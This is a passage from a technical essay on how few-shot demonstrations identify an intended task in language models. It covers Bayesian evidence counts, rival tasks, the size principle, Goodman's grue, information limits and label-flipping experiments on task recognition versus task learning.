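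For the duck and bear example, with its 5% label noise, the table gives the number of demonstrations at which the average evidence reduces a rival task to a hundredth of the intended task's weight.

| Demonstrations that separate the rival | Average evidence per demonstration | Number needed, equal priors | Number needed, rival starts 20 times heavier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.65 nats | 2 | 3 |
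| One in 4 | 0.66 nats | 7 | 12 |
| One in 50 | 0.053 nats | 87 | 144 |

If a prompt has all three kinds of rival, it needs the number of demonstrations in the last row. A prior of 20 to 1 against the intended task raises the evidence needed by about 3 nats, which a few good demonstrations can provide. This increase applies only once, whereas Theorem 17 counts the same imbalance again with every demonstration.

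An instruction that appears once also affects only β. Repeating it before every demonstration adds no evidence because the copies are not independent, but separately written paraphrases can add some. The same reasoning applies to a misleading instruction. Tong and colleagues gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model three-digit addition problems with a multiplication sign in place of the plus sign. The probabilities of the correct digits stabilized as the number of demonstrations rose towards 50. When each demonstration used a randomly chosen wrong sign, the probabilities kept fluctuating even in long prompts.

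Choosing demonstrations that distinguish between the likely tasks is often easier than adding more. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then gives the USA for the model to complete. Both pairs fit "capital" and "largest city", so the answer could be Washington or New York. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul rules out "capital". Replacing a single pair in the first prompt could change the answer, so unresolved ambiguity also makes a model sensitive to small edits.

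In their later experiment with countries and sports, the identifying examples paired a country with a distinctive national or traditional sport, while the ambiguous ones used a sport whose link to the country several rules could explain. These are the accuracies with eight demonstrations.

| Model | Ambiguous examples | Identifying examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 16.4% | 55.9% |
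| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 20.2% | 60.2% |

The larger model has nearly eight times as many parameters but scored only about four percentage points higher with either set. Switching from the ambiguous set to the identifying one raised the score by about 40 points, so using the larger model did not make up for the difference between the sets.

### Counting the rivals that survive

When labels contain no noise, a single separating demonstration eliminates a rival, and the question becomes one of counting. The bit-string tasks of Breslow and colleagues are a convenient case. There are 256 possible inputs. If a rival differs from the intended task on d of them, it survives n demonstrations only when all n inputs fall among the other 256 − d. For distinct inputs picked at random, the probability is

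(256 − d)/256 × (255 − d)/255 × …

with n factors in all.

Copying a string and reversing it give the same result for only 16 of the 256 possible strings, those that read the same in both directions. One random demonstration therefore fails to distinguish the two tasks with probability 1/16, and two distinct ones fail with probability 1/272. If a task instead copies every string except those 16, ten distinct random demonstrations fail to distinguish it from copying about 52% of the time.

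Breslow and colleagues' set has 100 tasks, so any intended task has 99 rivals. The chance that at least one rival fits all n random demonstrations is no greater than the sum of the rivals' separate chances. If every rival differs from the intended task on at least a share p of the inputs, that sum is at most 99 × (1 − p)^n. The table shows how many random demonstrations bring this limit below 1% for different numbers of rivals.

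| Share of inputs on which each rival differs | 1 rival | 99 rivals | 10,000 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 72 | 143 | 215 |
| 1/2 | 7 | 14 | 20 |
| 15/16 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The number of demonstrations needed depends much more on how similar the rival tasks are to the intended task than on how many rivals there are. Increasing the number of rivals from 99 to 10,000 raises it by at most 50%, while going from rivals that differ from the intended task on half of the inputs to rivals that differ on a sixteenth multiplies it by about ten.

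A close rival also has fewer chances to cause an error. After ten demonstrations, the rival that differs on 16 inputs disagrees about the next random query only 6.5% of the time. The chance that it fits all ten demonstrations and then gives a different answer to that query is therefore about 3.4%. The 1% limit that Breslow and colleagues calculated for eight demonstrations covers only cases of this kind, and it depends on how much their tasks differ. If all 99 rivals had differed from the intended task on exactly half of the inputs, the same calculation would have given a limit of 18%. The limit also depends on the inputs being random, which protects against a close rival only if the queries come from the same source as the demonstrations.

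A continuous family contains infinitely many tasks, but a finite set of reference functions can represent it. In *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026) choose this set so that every task lies within a distance r of at least one reference function. The number of reference functions grows as r^(−d), where d is the family's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of ways its tasks can vary. The demonstrations must then contain enough information to locate the task among the reference functions.

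Their experiment used quadratic functions of five variables, which have 21 coefficients. They trained one transformer on the whole family and another on a subfamily with only two dimensions, then tested both on functions from the subfamily. With four demonstrations, the mean squared error was 0.667 for the first and 0.078 for the second. Ridge regression, a standard curve-fitting method that fit each prompt from scratch, needed 20 demonstrations to beat 0.078. The narrower training reduced the number of demonstrations needed because it had already ruled out most of the other candidate functions, but it would not have helped in this way with a function outside the subfamily.

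### How the user chose the examples

These counts are based on inputs drawn at random, independently of the task. Often the choice of inputs is also evidence about the task. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum studied this with a game in which people see a few numbers between 1 and 100 that fit a hidden rule, then judge which other numbers fit it. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people tend to accept 32 and reject 10, even though "even numbers" fits the examples as well as "powers of two" does.

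Examples that are all powers of two would be more surprising if the rule were "even" than if it were "powers of two". Leaving out 1, there are six powers of two up to 100 and 50 even numbers. If the examples are drawn at random from the numbers that fit the rule, each has probability 1/6 under "powers of two" and 1/50 under "even". Four examples therefore favour "powers of two" by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. Tenenbaum called this the size principle. When two rules fit the examples, each new example shifts weight towards the rule that covers fewer cases.

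Now suppose that someone picks numbers at random from 1 to 100 and labels each one as fitting the rule or not. The same four numbers would be labelled "fits" under both rules, so they would not favour either. Only an even number that isn't a power of two, such as 10, could separate them. The same examples can therefore favour one rule over the other by 4,800 to 1 or not at all, depending on how they were chosen.

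The size principle needs a sensible prior. "Powers of two except 32" covers only five numbers, so the four examples favour it over "powers of two" by about 2 to 1. People ignore it because such an odd rule seems unlikely to begin with. A learner without such a prior would prefer the narrowest rule available, the list of examples itself.

The cloud-storage prompt, with its two Japanese names and its query for Margaret Richards, shows the effect in an ordinary request. Suppose that "always use Japan" is a rule for a Japanese office, where 90% of names are Japanese, and "match the region to the name" is a rule for a worldwide company, where 5% are. Two Japanese names then favour "always use Japan" by 18 × 18, or 324 to 1. The query reduces this to about 34 to 1, because a non-Japanese name is 9.5 times as likely in the worldwide company. Most of this evidence disappears if the user took the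 first two names that came to mind, and the prompt does not show whether that happened.

A user who knows the likely competing tasks can single out the intended one with fewer examples than random selection would need. In learning theory, the teaching dimension of a concept is the smallest number of labelled examples that fit it and no other concept in the set, and the teaching dimension of the set is the largest such number for any of its concepts. For rules of the form "every number from k upwards", a teacher needs two examples, one showing that k fits and one showing that k − 1 does not. Someone labelling random numbers from 1 to 100, without repeats, would need about 67 on average to include both. In the country prompt, pairing Australia with Canberra separates "capital" from "largest city" in a single demonstration. Countries like France and Japan, whose capitals are also their largest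 cities, fit both tasks no matter how many the user includes.

Teaching dimension counts only examples that eliminate a rival, so it can miss evidence that a Bayesian learner would use. If a teacher can show only examples that fit the rule, 10 eliminates "powers of two" (2, 4, 8, ...) when the rule is "even". But no example can eliminate "even" when the rule is "powers of two", because every power of two is even. Only the size principle can then shift weight towards the narrower rule, and only if the learner assumes that the examples were drawn from the rule being taught.

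Even a perfect teacher may need many examples when some candidate rules differ only by an exception. Suppose the possible rules for the numbers 1 to 100 are "no number fits" and, for each number, "only this number fits". Showing the one number that fits is enough to teach any "only this number fits" rule. Teaching "no number fits" takes all 100 examples, because any number left out could still be the one that fits. Similarly, a user who wants a rule applied without exception would have to demonstrate every input that the model might treat as an exception.

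## When no number of demonstrations is enough

The counts so far apply only if a separating demonstration eventually appears. None will appear if the demonstrations come from a source with no separating inputs. More demonstrations of the same kind also fail if too little of what the user knows reaches the model, or if the model gives the intended task no prior weight.

### Tasks that agree on every available input

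Suppose a user demonstrates how to add sales tax to invoices. Every invoice dates from 2026, when the rate is 20%. The intended task could be to add 20%, or to add whatever rate applies on the invoice date. If the rate rises to 22% in 2027, the two tasks require different totals for a 2027 invoice, but they require the same total for every invoice the user has.

Call the tasks A and B and the demonstrations d₁ to dₙ. Bayes' rule gives

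p(A | d₁…dₙ) / p(B | d₁…dₙ) = [p(A) / p(B)] × [p(d₁ | A) / p(d₁ | B)] × … × [p(dₙ | A) / p(dₙ | B)]

= [p(A) / p(B)] × 1 × … × 1 = p(A) / p(B)

Like the duck and researcher sentences, the invoices are equally probable under both tasks, so even ten thousand of them don't change the ratio. The ratio could change only if the user's choice of invoices was itself evidence about the task, as in Tenenbaum's number game.

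*Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* proves that extra text cannot make a prompt more ambiguous if the leading task makes that text at least as probable as every other task does. The invoices meet this condition, but A and B make them equally probable, so they don't reduce the ambiguity between A and B either.

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) analyses an idealised version of attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a transformer gives to each earlier part of the text. When two tasks are equally likely and every example is ambiguous between them, the best prediction is the midpoint between their answers. If one task required 10 and the other 20, the prediction would be 15, which is wrong for both. When the prompt also contains examples that separate the tasks, the optimal mechanism gives no weight to the ambiguous ones.

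### Goodman's grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described an extreme case in 1955. Given some future date, an object is "grue" if it is green and observed before that date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) points out that, until the date arrives, the data support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well.

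Every task has rivals of this kind, so only a prior can favour one continuation over another. Suppose every function from eight-bit strings to eight-bit strings has the same prior probability. After demonstrations of 255 of the 256 possible inputs, 256 functions still fit, and each gives a different output for the last input. Each output therefore still has a probability of 1/256, as it did before the first demonstration.

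Goodman answers the objection that "green" is simpler than "grue" by arguing that simplicity depends on the language, as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains. Let "bleen" mean blue before the date and green after it. Someone whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before the date and bleen after it. The paper compares this to a programming language that has no multiplication, only the function F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy.

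Such a language can still express multiplication if it has addition and multiplication by constants, because xy = [F(x, y) + F(x, x) − 33x + y] / 2. This formula is longer by only a fixed amount, so a prior that favours short descriptions would put multiplication at a fixed disadvantage, which enough separating examples could overcome. Before the chosen date, no example separates "green" from "grue", so whatever preference the language creates will last.

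Goodman argued that people project "green" into the future because they have successfully done so before. A language model's training could play a similar role, since human writing contains many more rules like "green" than like "grue". That would deal with most of the absurd rivals, but it wouldn't help much with the invoices, where both tasks are sensible and common.

Goodman's observer cannot inspect a future emerald today, but the user can make up an invoice dated 2027 and write down the right total. One such demonstration separates the tasks, and so does an instruction to use the rate on the invoice date. Either way, the user has to think of the rival task first. If the user will only ever send invoices from 2026, the tasks don't need to be separated.

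### Too little information about the task

*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) models a prompt as a message sent over a channel with limited capacity. The user knows the task and writes a prompt. A "prompt interpreter" turns the prompt into an internal version and may lose details through summarising, truncation or safety filtering. A "base solver" then answers the query using only the internal version. The interpreter and solver are two roles of the same language model and need not correspond to separate parts of it.

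The main example is a patient whose pain has a severity between 0 and 1. The patient reports it on a ten-point scale, so severities of 0.41 and 0.49 both become a 5. The ideal prediction of how much treatment the patient needs is a normal distribution centred on the true severity, with variance σ². If the model centres its prediction on μ when the severity is θ, the KL divergence between the ideal prediction and the model's is (θ − μ)² / 2σ².

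For a report of 5, the best centre is 0.45, the middle of the interval. If all severities are equally likely, the average squared distance from the middle of an interval 0.1 wide is 0.1²/12, or 1/1,200. The average loss therefore cannot fall below 1/(2,400σ²), which is about 0.04 nats if σ is 0.1 and 4.2 nats if σ is 0.01. Training on more patients doesn't lower this minimum, because the model never receives the exact severity. Using a 100-point scale would make the minimum 100 times smaller.

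The general result depends on mutual information, which measures how much the internal version reduces uncertainty about the task on average. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely tasks. Identifying one of them takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the internal version carries only 6 bits about the task, 4 bits of uncertainty remain. Fano's inequality relates this remainder to the error rate of the best guess:

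remaining uncertainty ≤ 1 + (error rate) × log₂(number of tasks)

Whether the guess is right accounts for at most one bit of uncertainty. When it is wrong, which task is right accounts for at most another 10 bits. Therefore 4 ≤ 1 + 10 × (error rate), so the error rate is at least 30%.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives a tighter form of the inequality, which becomes an equality when wrong guesses are spread evenly over the other tasks. With 1,024 tasks and 6 bits, the tighter minimum error rate is 31%. Reaching it takes at least 1,024 different internal versions, one for each possible guess. If the interpreter could produce only 64 versions, the solver could guess at most 64 of the tasks correctly, and the error rate would be at least 94%. The table compares these minimum error rates.

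| Information about the task | Simple Fano bound | Sharper bound | Limit on the number of versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 50% | 50% | 98% (16 versions) |
| 6 bits | 30% | 31% | 94% (64 versions) |
| 8 bits | 10% | 14% | 75% (256 versions) |
| 9 bits | 0% | 7% | 50% (512 versions) |
| 10 bits | 0% | 0% | 0% (1,024 versions) |

Mguni and colleagues turn the error rate into a loss. They take K equally likely tasks with a combined prior weight of α, and assume that no single set of predictions can have an average KL divergence below δ from any two of them. If at most B nats of information about the task reach the solver, the user's expected loss is at least

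α × δ × [1 − (B + log 2) / log K]

whenever the bracket is positive. When the solver's predictions fit a wrong task at least as well as the right one, the loss on the right one is at least the average of the two, and so at least δ. Fano's inequality limits how rarely this can happen. With 1,024 tasks, 6 bits, α = 1 and δ = 0.5 nats, the floor is 0.15 nats.

Their second floor on the loss comes from a restriction on the answers the model may give. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of needing urgent care, but a safety rule stops the model from predicting more than 50%. The closest permitted answer has a loss of 0.37 nats. If this happens in a tenth of cases, the average loss is at least 0.037 nats. More demonstrations don't help, because the floor remains even when the model has identified exactly what the user wants. Only a change to the rule would remove it, and there may be good reasons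 to keep the rule.

### How firm the information floor is

Mguni and colleagues conclude that some families of tasks are beyond any prompted model, however many examples the prompt contains. This is because the limit B already covers everything in the prompt, including the demonstrations. They prove what follows if the limit is low, but do not show that any particular model has a low limit. A message of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could in principle distinguish about 10⁵⁰⁰ tasks, so when too little information gets through, it is usually because the user left something out or the interpreter dropped it. They acknowledge that a longer prompt does not necessarily help. For example, adding a thousand more invoices from 2026 would not help.

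The limit can rise during a conversation. If a prompt narrows 1,024 equally likely tasks to 16, the answers to four well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the right one. A tool could supply the same information without another message from the user, for instance by looking up the tax rate or the patient's records. Mguni and colleagues suggest interaction, structured prompts, images and external memory. These remedies work only if the interpreter preserves the added detail.

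Even the limit in the pain scale example depends on the assumption that a given severity always produces the same report. If a patient's pain varied a little from moment to moment, someone at 0.49 would sometimes report a 6 and someone at 0.41 almost never would. We could then estimate the severity more precisely from the share of 6s over many reports than from any single report. The example is also closer to a missing fact than to an unclear task, in the terms that Tamkin and colleagues used for the nurse and the doctor's phone, though the arithmetic is the same in both cases.

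KL loss can have a floor even when every patient gets the right treatment. Suppose a doctor has two treatments, one for severities below 0.5 and one for the rest. A ten-point report always shows which treatment is right, although the floor is 1/(2,400σ²). If the threshold were 0.45, the right treatment would be uncertain only for patients who reported a 5. They make up a tenth of all patients, and either treatment would be wrong for half of them, so the overall error rate would be 5%. A question about severity would be worth asking only in that group.

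### A task with no prior weight

A task with a prior of zero also has a posterior of zero, whatever the prompt contains, even if it includes an instruction that describes the task perfectly. Tong and colleagues note that an ideal Bayesian predictor can then only mix the predictions of the tasks its prior includes.

A very small prior is a much milder problem. In the bound from *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, the speed of identification depends on the logarithm of one over the prior. A prior of one in a million takes 13.8 nats of evidence to overcome, and six demonstrations like the bear sentence provide more than that on average.

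Suppose the user wants the label X only for sentences with an animal outdoors, but the model's two candidate tasks are "animal" and "outdoors", with equal priors and 5% label noise.

| Sentence type | Share of demonstrations | Intended label | "Animal" label | "Outdoors" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The duck is in the canyon | 25% | X | X | X |
| The bear is in the museum | 30% | Y | X | Y |
| The hiker is in the meadow | 20% | Y | Y | X |
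| The researcher is in the museum | 25% | Y | Y | Y |

The "animal" rule is wrong on 30% of sentences and the "outdoors" rule on 20%. On each sentence a rule gets wrong, its log-likelihood falls by an average of 2.65 nats relative to the intended task, so the KL divergence from the intended task is 0.80 nats for "animal" and 0.53 for "outdoors". The difference of about 0.27 nats accumulates with each demonstration. After 20 demonstrations, the average evidence favours "outdoors" by about 200 to 1, and after 50 by more than 500,000 to 1. The model would still mislabel one sentence in five, even though the prompt would look almost perfectly clear by the measure of ambiguity from the last section.

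Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a general version of this result. When the true distribution is outside the prior's range, the posterior concentrates near the distribution within that range that has the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Their theorem requires enough prior weight near that distribution and a limit on how complex the set of candidates is. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, gave examples in which the usual condition on prior weight is not enough alone. When the list of tasks is short and one clearly fits best, the averaging in the table is enough to show the concentration.

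*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that the posterior may end up confined to a set of several candidates and never settle on fixed weights within it.

### Confidence in the wrong task

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied two equally wrong candidates to explain why Bayesian methods often report near-certainty about evolutionary trees, even when different analyses support conflicting trees. In their simplest example, a coin is fair, but the only candidates are a 40% and a 60% chance of heads. By symmetry, one might expect each candidate's posterior probability to stay near one half.

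Instead, the posterior usually comes to favour one candidate strongly. Each head favours the 60% candidate by a factor of 1.5, and each tail favours the other by the same factor, so only the difference between the two counts matters. With 506 heads in 1,000 tosses, the difference is 12 and the odds are 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, in favour of the 60% candidate. Both candidates keep a posterior above 1% in only 27% of datasets of 1,000 tosses, and in fewer than 1% of datasets of a million.

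Adding more demonstrations from 2026 didn't help distinguish the two invoice tasks, because each demonstration gave no evidence for one over the other. In the coin example, each toss does give evidence. This evidence averages zero, but its running total drifts further from zero as the tosses accumulate. The same would happen with "animal" and "outdoors" if the bear and hiker sentences were equally common. Different sets of demonstrations for the same intended task could then make the model confident in opposite rules.

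A slightly better candidate wins eventually, but this can take thousands of observations. Yang and Zhu replaced the 40% candidate with 42%, which is closer to the true value than 60%. In 14.8% of datasets of 1,000 tosses, the 60% candidate still had a posterior probability above 99%. The chance of this happening stayed above 1% for every dataset size from 36 to 11,611 tosses.

These theorems describe exact Bayesian updating on independent observations, so they show what could happen in a language model without establishing that it does. A posterior only compares the candidates with each other, so it can't show that all of them fit badly, but checking them against the demonstrations can. In the "animal outdoors" example, the "outdoors" rule would contradict about 23 of every 100 labels, while noise alone would account for five. A user could look for the same kind of mismatch by holding out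 some of the demonstrations and testing the model on them.

### Building the missing task from parts

Further training could give the intended task some prior probability, but it changes the model's weights. Tong and colleagues analyse an alternative that doesn't, which is to split the task into steps the model already knows. A prompt could ask whether the sentence mentions an animal, then whether the place is outdoors, and finally ask for an X if both answers are yes. The model then doesn't have to find "animal outdoors" among the tasks it knows. It still needs demonstrations that identify each step, and someone has to supply the plan, since the analysis doesn't cover how a model would find one.

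Errors add up across steps, so a plan with ten steps that each fail 1% of the time could fail up to 10% of the time. A single unfamiliar step can also undo the plan's benefit. Tong and colleagues illustrated this with seven-digit addition in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. One plan used only operations they had trained the model on, such as six-digit addition. The other included seven-digit additions among its steps and did worse than asking for the answer directly.

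## Recognising a familiar task and learning a new one

A model can respond to a prompt by recognising a familiar task, which means selecting one that already has weight in the prior, or by learning a new mapping from inputs to outputs from the demonstrations. Learning therefore seems to allow the model to perform an intended task that has no prior weight.

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan and colleagues (2023) distinguish task recognition from task learning by the information each uses. Recognition uses the demonstrated inputs and the set of labels but ignores which label goes with which input, while learning depends on those pairings. For example, movie reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification. Mao and colleagues instead base the distinction on whether the rule behind the demonstrations appeared in training. The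 two definitions classify the "animal" and "outdoors" tasks differently because these tasks share the same sentences and labels. If a model knows both rules and uses the label on the bear sentence to choose between them, Mao and colleagues would call that recognition, but Pan and colleagues' definition excludes it.

Recognition and learning fail differently when a prompt is ambiguous. Suppose a hospital labels patients' comments "positive" when they report a problem, as with a positive test result. A model that relied on recognition would treat this as ordinary sentiment classification and label praise "positive", however many demonstrations showed the reverse. A model that learned from the pairs would label it correctly. If the hospital used the words in the ordinary way but its staff had mislabelled some comments, the mistakes would not affect recognition, but learning might reproduce them.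 Recognition also works for inputs unlike any demonstration, because the model learned the task in training. A new rule must be inferred from the demonstrations alone, and several rules may fit them but give different answers for other inputs.

### Changing the labels

Researchers have tried to tell recognition and learning apart by altering the labels in the demonstrations.

| Labels in the demonstrations | Expected from recognition alone | Expected from learning |
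|---|---|---|
| Random | The usual answers | No consistent rule to find |
| Flipped, such as "negative" for praise | The usual answers | Reversed answers |
| Meaningless, such as "foo" and "bar" | Guesses | Correct use of the new labels |

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, the six-billion-parameter GPT-J kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple-choice tasks, though it lost nearly ten points on classification.

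Other changes often hurt performance more. Replacing the demonstrated inputs with unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels directly from inputs. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing what kind of text, answers and format to expect. But random labels don't offer a consistent alternative to the usual task, so the result shows that recognising a familiar task can be enough but doesn't show that models are unable to learn a new one.

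In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) flipped every label in the demonstrations, which gave models a consistent alternative to the usual task. They gave 16 demonstrations per class and scored the answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations would score below 50% on these two-class tasks. Small models mostly kept giving the usual answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%; a perfect reversal would have brought it to 9.7%. The original GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion parameters, fell no further than about chance.

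With the 5% label noise of the duck and bear example, each flipped label gives 2.94 nats of evidence against the usual meaning, so 32 of them give about 94. By Bayes' rule, a predictor would still prefer the usual meaning only if its prior odds for that meaning were at least about 10⁴¹ to 1. A small model that keeps the usual meaning therefore behaves as if the flipped task had almost no prior weight, or as if labels were very weak evidence. If the assumed label noise were 45%, the same 32 labels would favour the flipped task by only about 600 to 1.

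When Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", large models lost little accuracy but small ones lost more. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM was near chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters but well above it with 540 billion. Further training on written instructions raised the smallest PaLM's accuracy with meaningless labels by 9.6 points. With flipped labels, however, the instruction-trained versions never fell below chance, whereas the originals went as low as 31%. Such training does not always prevent a reversal, since text-davinci-002 reversed its answers despite having received it.

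Pan and colleagues compared correct, random and abstract labels on 16 datasets, using three model families with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. For the abstract labels, they randomly assigned numbers to the classes in each prompt and removed any task description. Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as model size and the number of demonstrations increased, and even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about ten points above the random baseline with eight demonstrations. Accuracy with abstract labels rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model were as accurate with abstract labels as with correct, natural ones.

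The largest GPT-3 could therefore learn new names for the classes but could not reverse the old ones, plausibly because the existing meaning of a word like "positive" conflicts with the reversed demonstrations, whereas a number has little meaning to interfere. Pan and colleagues caution that learning new names may be an advanced form of recognition. A model that learns that 0 stands for praise is still using a concept of sentiment it already had.

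### What newer models do

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, flipped the labels in demonstrations given to eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight demonstrations, the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.5% on movie reviews when the labels were correct and 47.4% when they were flipped. The paper concludes that models of this size cannot flip their labels, but its main measure is always zero because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its reversal, which no answer can do. The accuracies suggest that the flipped labels moved the model about halfway towards reversing its answers. One flipped demonstration lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so more of them might have moved the model further.

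*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested, including two with about 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, could learn tasks in which labels such as "hate" and "non-hate" were swapped. Learning flipped labels therefore does not always require models as large as Wei and colleagues found necessary, though the two studies used different models, tasks and prompts. Flipped labels can still be harder to learn than ordinary ones. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), models from the LLaMA and Falcon families usually did significantly worse with flipped labels, even when the prompt was as long as the model allowed.

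A rule over several attributes is a harder test of learning, because familiar labels provide little information about the rule. Liu and colleagues used rules such as "at least two of these three conditions hold" and gave 100 or 200 demonstrations, enough to single out one rule. Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters labelled 67% to 83% of new cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, so they had learned some, but far from all, of what the demonstrations contained.

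Liu and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to state such rules and apply them. Its accuracy rose from 64% to 98% on new rules of the same form, and from 66% to 99% on rules that joined conditions with "or", which it had not seen in training. The demonstrations had already contained enough information, and the model could use it once training had made that kind of rule familiar.

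Recognition and learning also appear to use partly different parts of the model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) identified separate attention heads for each (a head is one of the parallel units that carry out attention in a transformer). Recognition heads move the model's internal state towards a region associated with the task, and learning heads turn it within that region towards the right label. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

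### Two regimes of one Bayesian model

Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, showed that a single Bayesian predictor can move from recognising a familiar task to learning a new one as demonstrations accumulate, so the two need not be separate processes. Their tasks are linear functions, y = w·x plus noise, and each task also has a typical input μ. The tasks fall into M groups. Group m has a prior weight πₘ, and its tasks are scattered around a centre (μₘ, wₘ).

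Demonstrations change the posterior in two ways. They change the weight of each group, and they shift each group's centre towards the demonstrated function. Writing π̃ₘ and w̃ₘ for the new weight and the new centre, the prediction for a query x is

x · (π̃₁w̃₁ + … + π̃_M w̃_M)

If the groups are tight, a few demonstrations mostly change the weights. Lin and Lee call this regime task retrieval. With many demonstrations, the shifts dominate and the prior matters less and less, which they call task learning. When x is a single number, the shifted centre is

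w̃ₘ = (wₘ + δ Σ xᵢyᵢ) / (1 + δ Σ xᵢ²)

where δ is the variance of the slopes within a group divided by the variance of the label noise. A tight group has a small δ, so it takes many demonstrations to move it.

Suppose tasks in group A have inputs and slopes around +1, tasks in group B have inputs and slopes around −1, and B is 20 times as common as A. The user wants a slope of −1 but happens to pick inputs at +1, so every demonstration pairs the input 1 with the output −1. The inputs have a variance of 1, the label noise has a variance of 2, δ is 0.01, and each group's typical input is fixed. Each input then favours A by 2 nats, and each label initially favours B by about 1 nat. The query's input is also 1, so it is evidence for A even before any demonstrations.

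| Demonstrations | Weight of A | Slope at A's centre | Prediction (correct answer −1) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 1.00 | −0.46 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 3.40 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 3.43 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 300 | 1.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | −0.82 | −0.82 | 0.03 |

The first few demonstrations retrieve group A, the wrong group, because their inputs look typical of it. Group B has the right slope but never becomes the more probable group again, because every new input is evidence against it. The answer improves only because the slope estimated under group A changes. The error takes about 270 demonstrations to return to its level with none. If the slopes within each group had ten times the variance, about 27 would be enough.

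Lin and Lee call this initial rise in error "early ascent". They prove that it occurs when the groups are tight enough and the most misleading one would give a larger error than the model makes without demonstrations. They suggest that it explains GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, where accuracy fell from 76.2% with no demonstrations to 72.5% with one, then rose to 86.4% with several. Xie and colleagues had attributed a similar dip to the unfamiliar structure of prompts, and we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

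One of Lin and Lee's prompts shows a wrong retrieval more directly. It contained an English question about the colour of an apple, the Korean translation of that question, and an English question about the colour of a banana. GPT-3.5 answered the second question in Korean, saying that bananas are yellow, instead of translating it.

The model also predicts the opposite problem, in which learning displaces a task that the demonstrations at first helped to retrieve. Lin and Lee gave GPT-4 demonstrations of an altered form of addition and compared its answers with the results of both ordinary and altered addition.

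| Demonstrations | Matched ordinary addition | Matched altered addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% |

GPT-4 mostly did ordinary addition after one or two demonstrations and mostly followed the altered rule after eight or more. If the user wanted the altered rule, a test with two demonstrations would have made GPT-4 seem unable to learn it. If the user wanted ordinary addition but had made a consistent mistake in the demonstrations, a longer prompt would have made GPT-4 more likely to repeat the mistake.

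Lin and Lee predicted that random labels would also start to hurt in long prompts, as the model begins to fit them. Neither Min and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues had used more than 32 demonstrations. When Lin and Lee used more, with newer models, errors began to rise, and much sooner than with correct labels. The finding that labels hardly matter therefore seems to hold only for short prompts.

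### From a list of tasks to a whole family

Lin and Lee's predictor can learn because its prior covers every slope, including slopes far from any centre. Training data contain only a finite number of tasks, so it isn't obvious how a model would acquire such a prior. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* by varying the number of training tasks. Each task was a linear function with eight coefficients drawn from a normal distribution, and each prompt contained up to 16 noisy input-output pairs.

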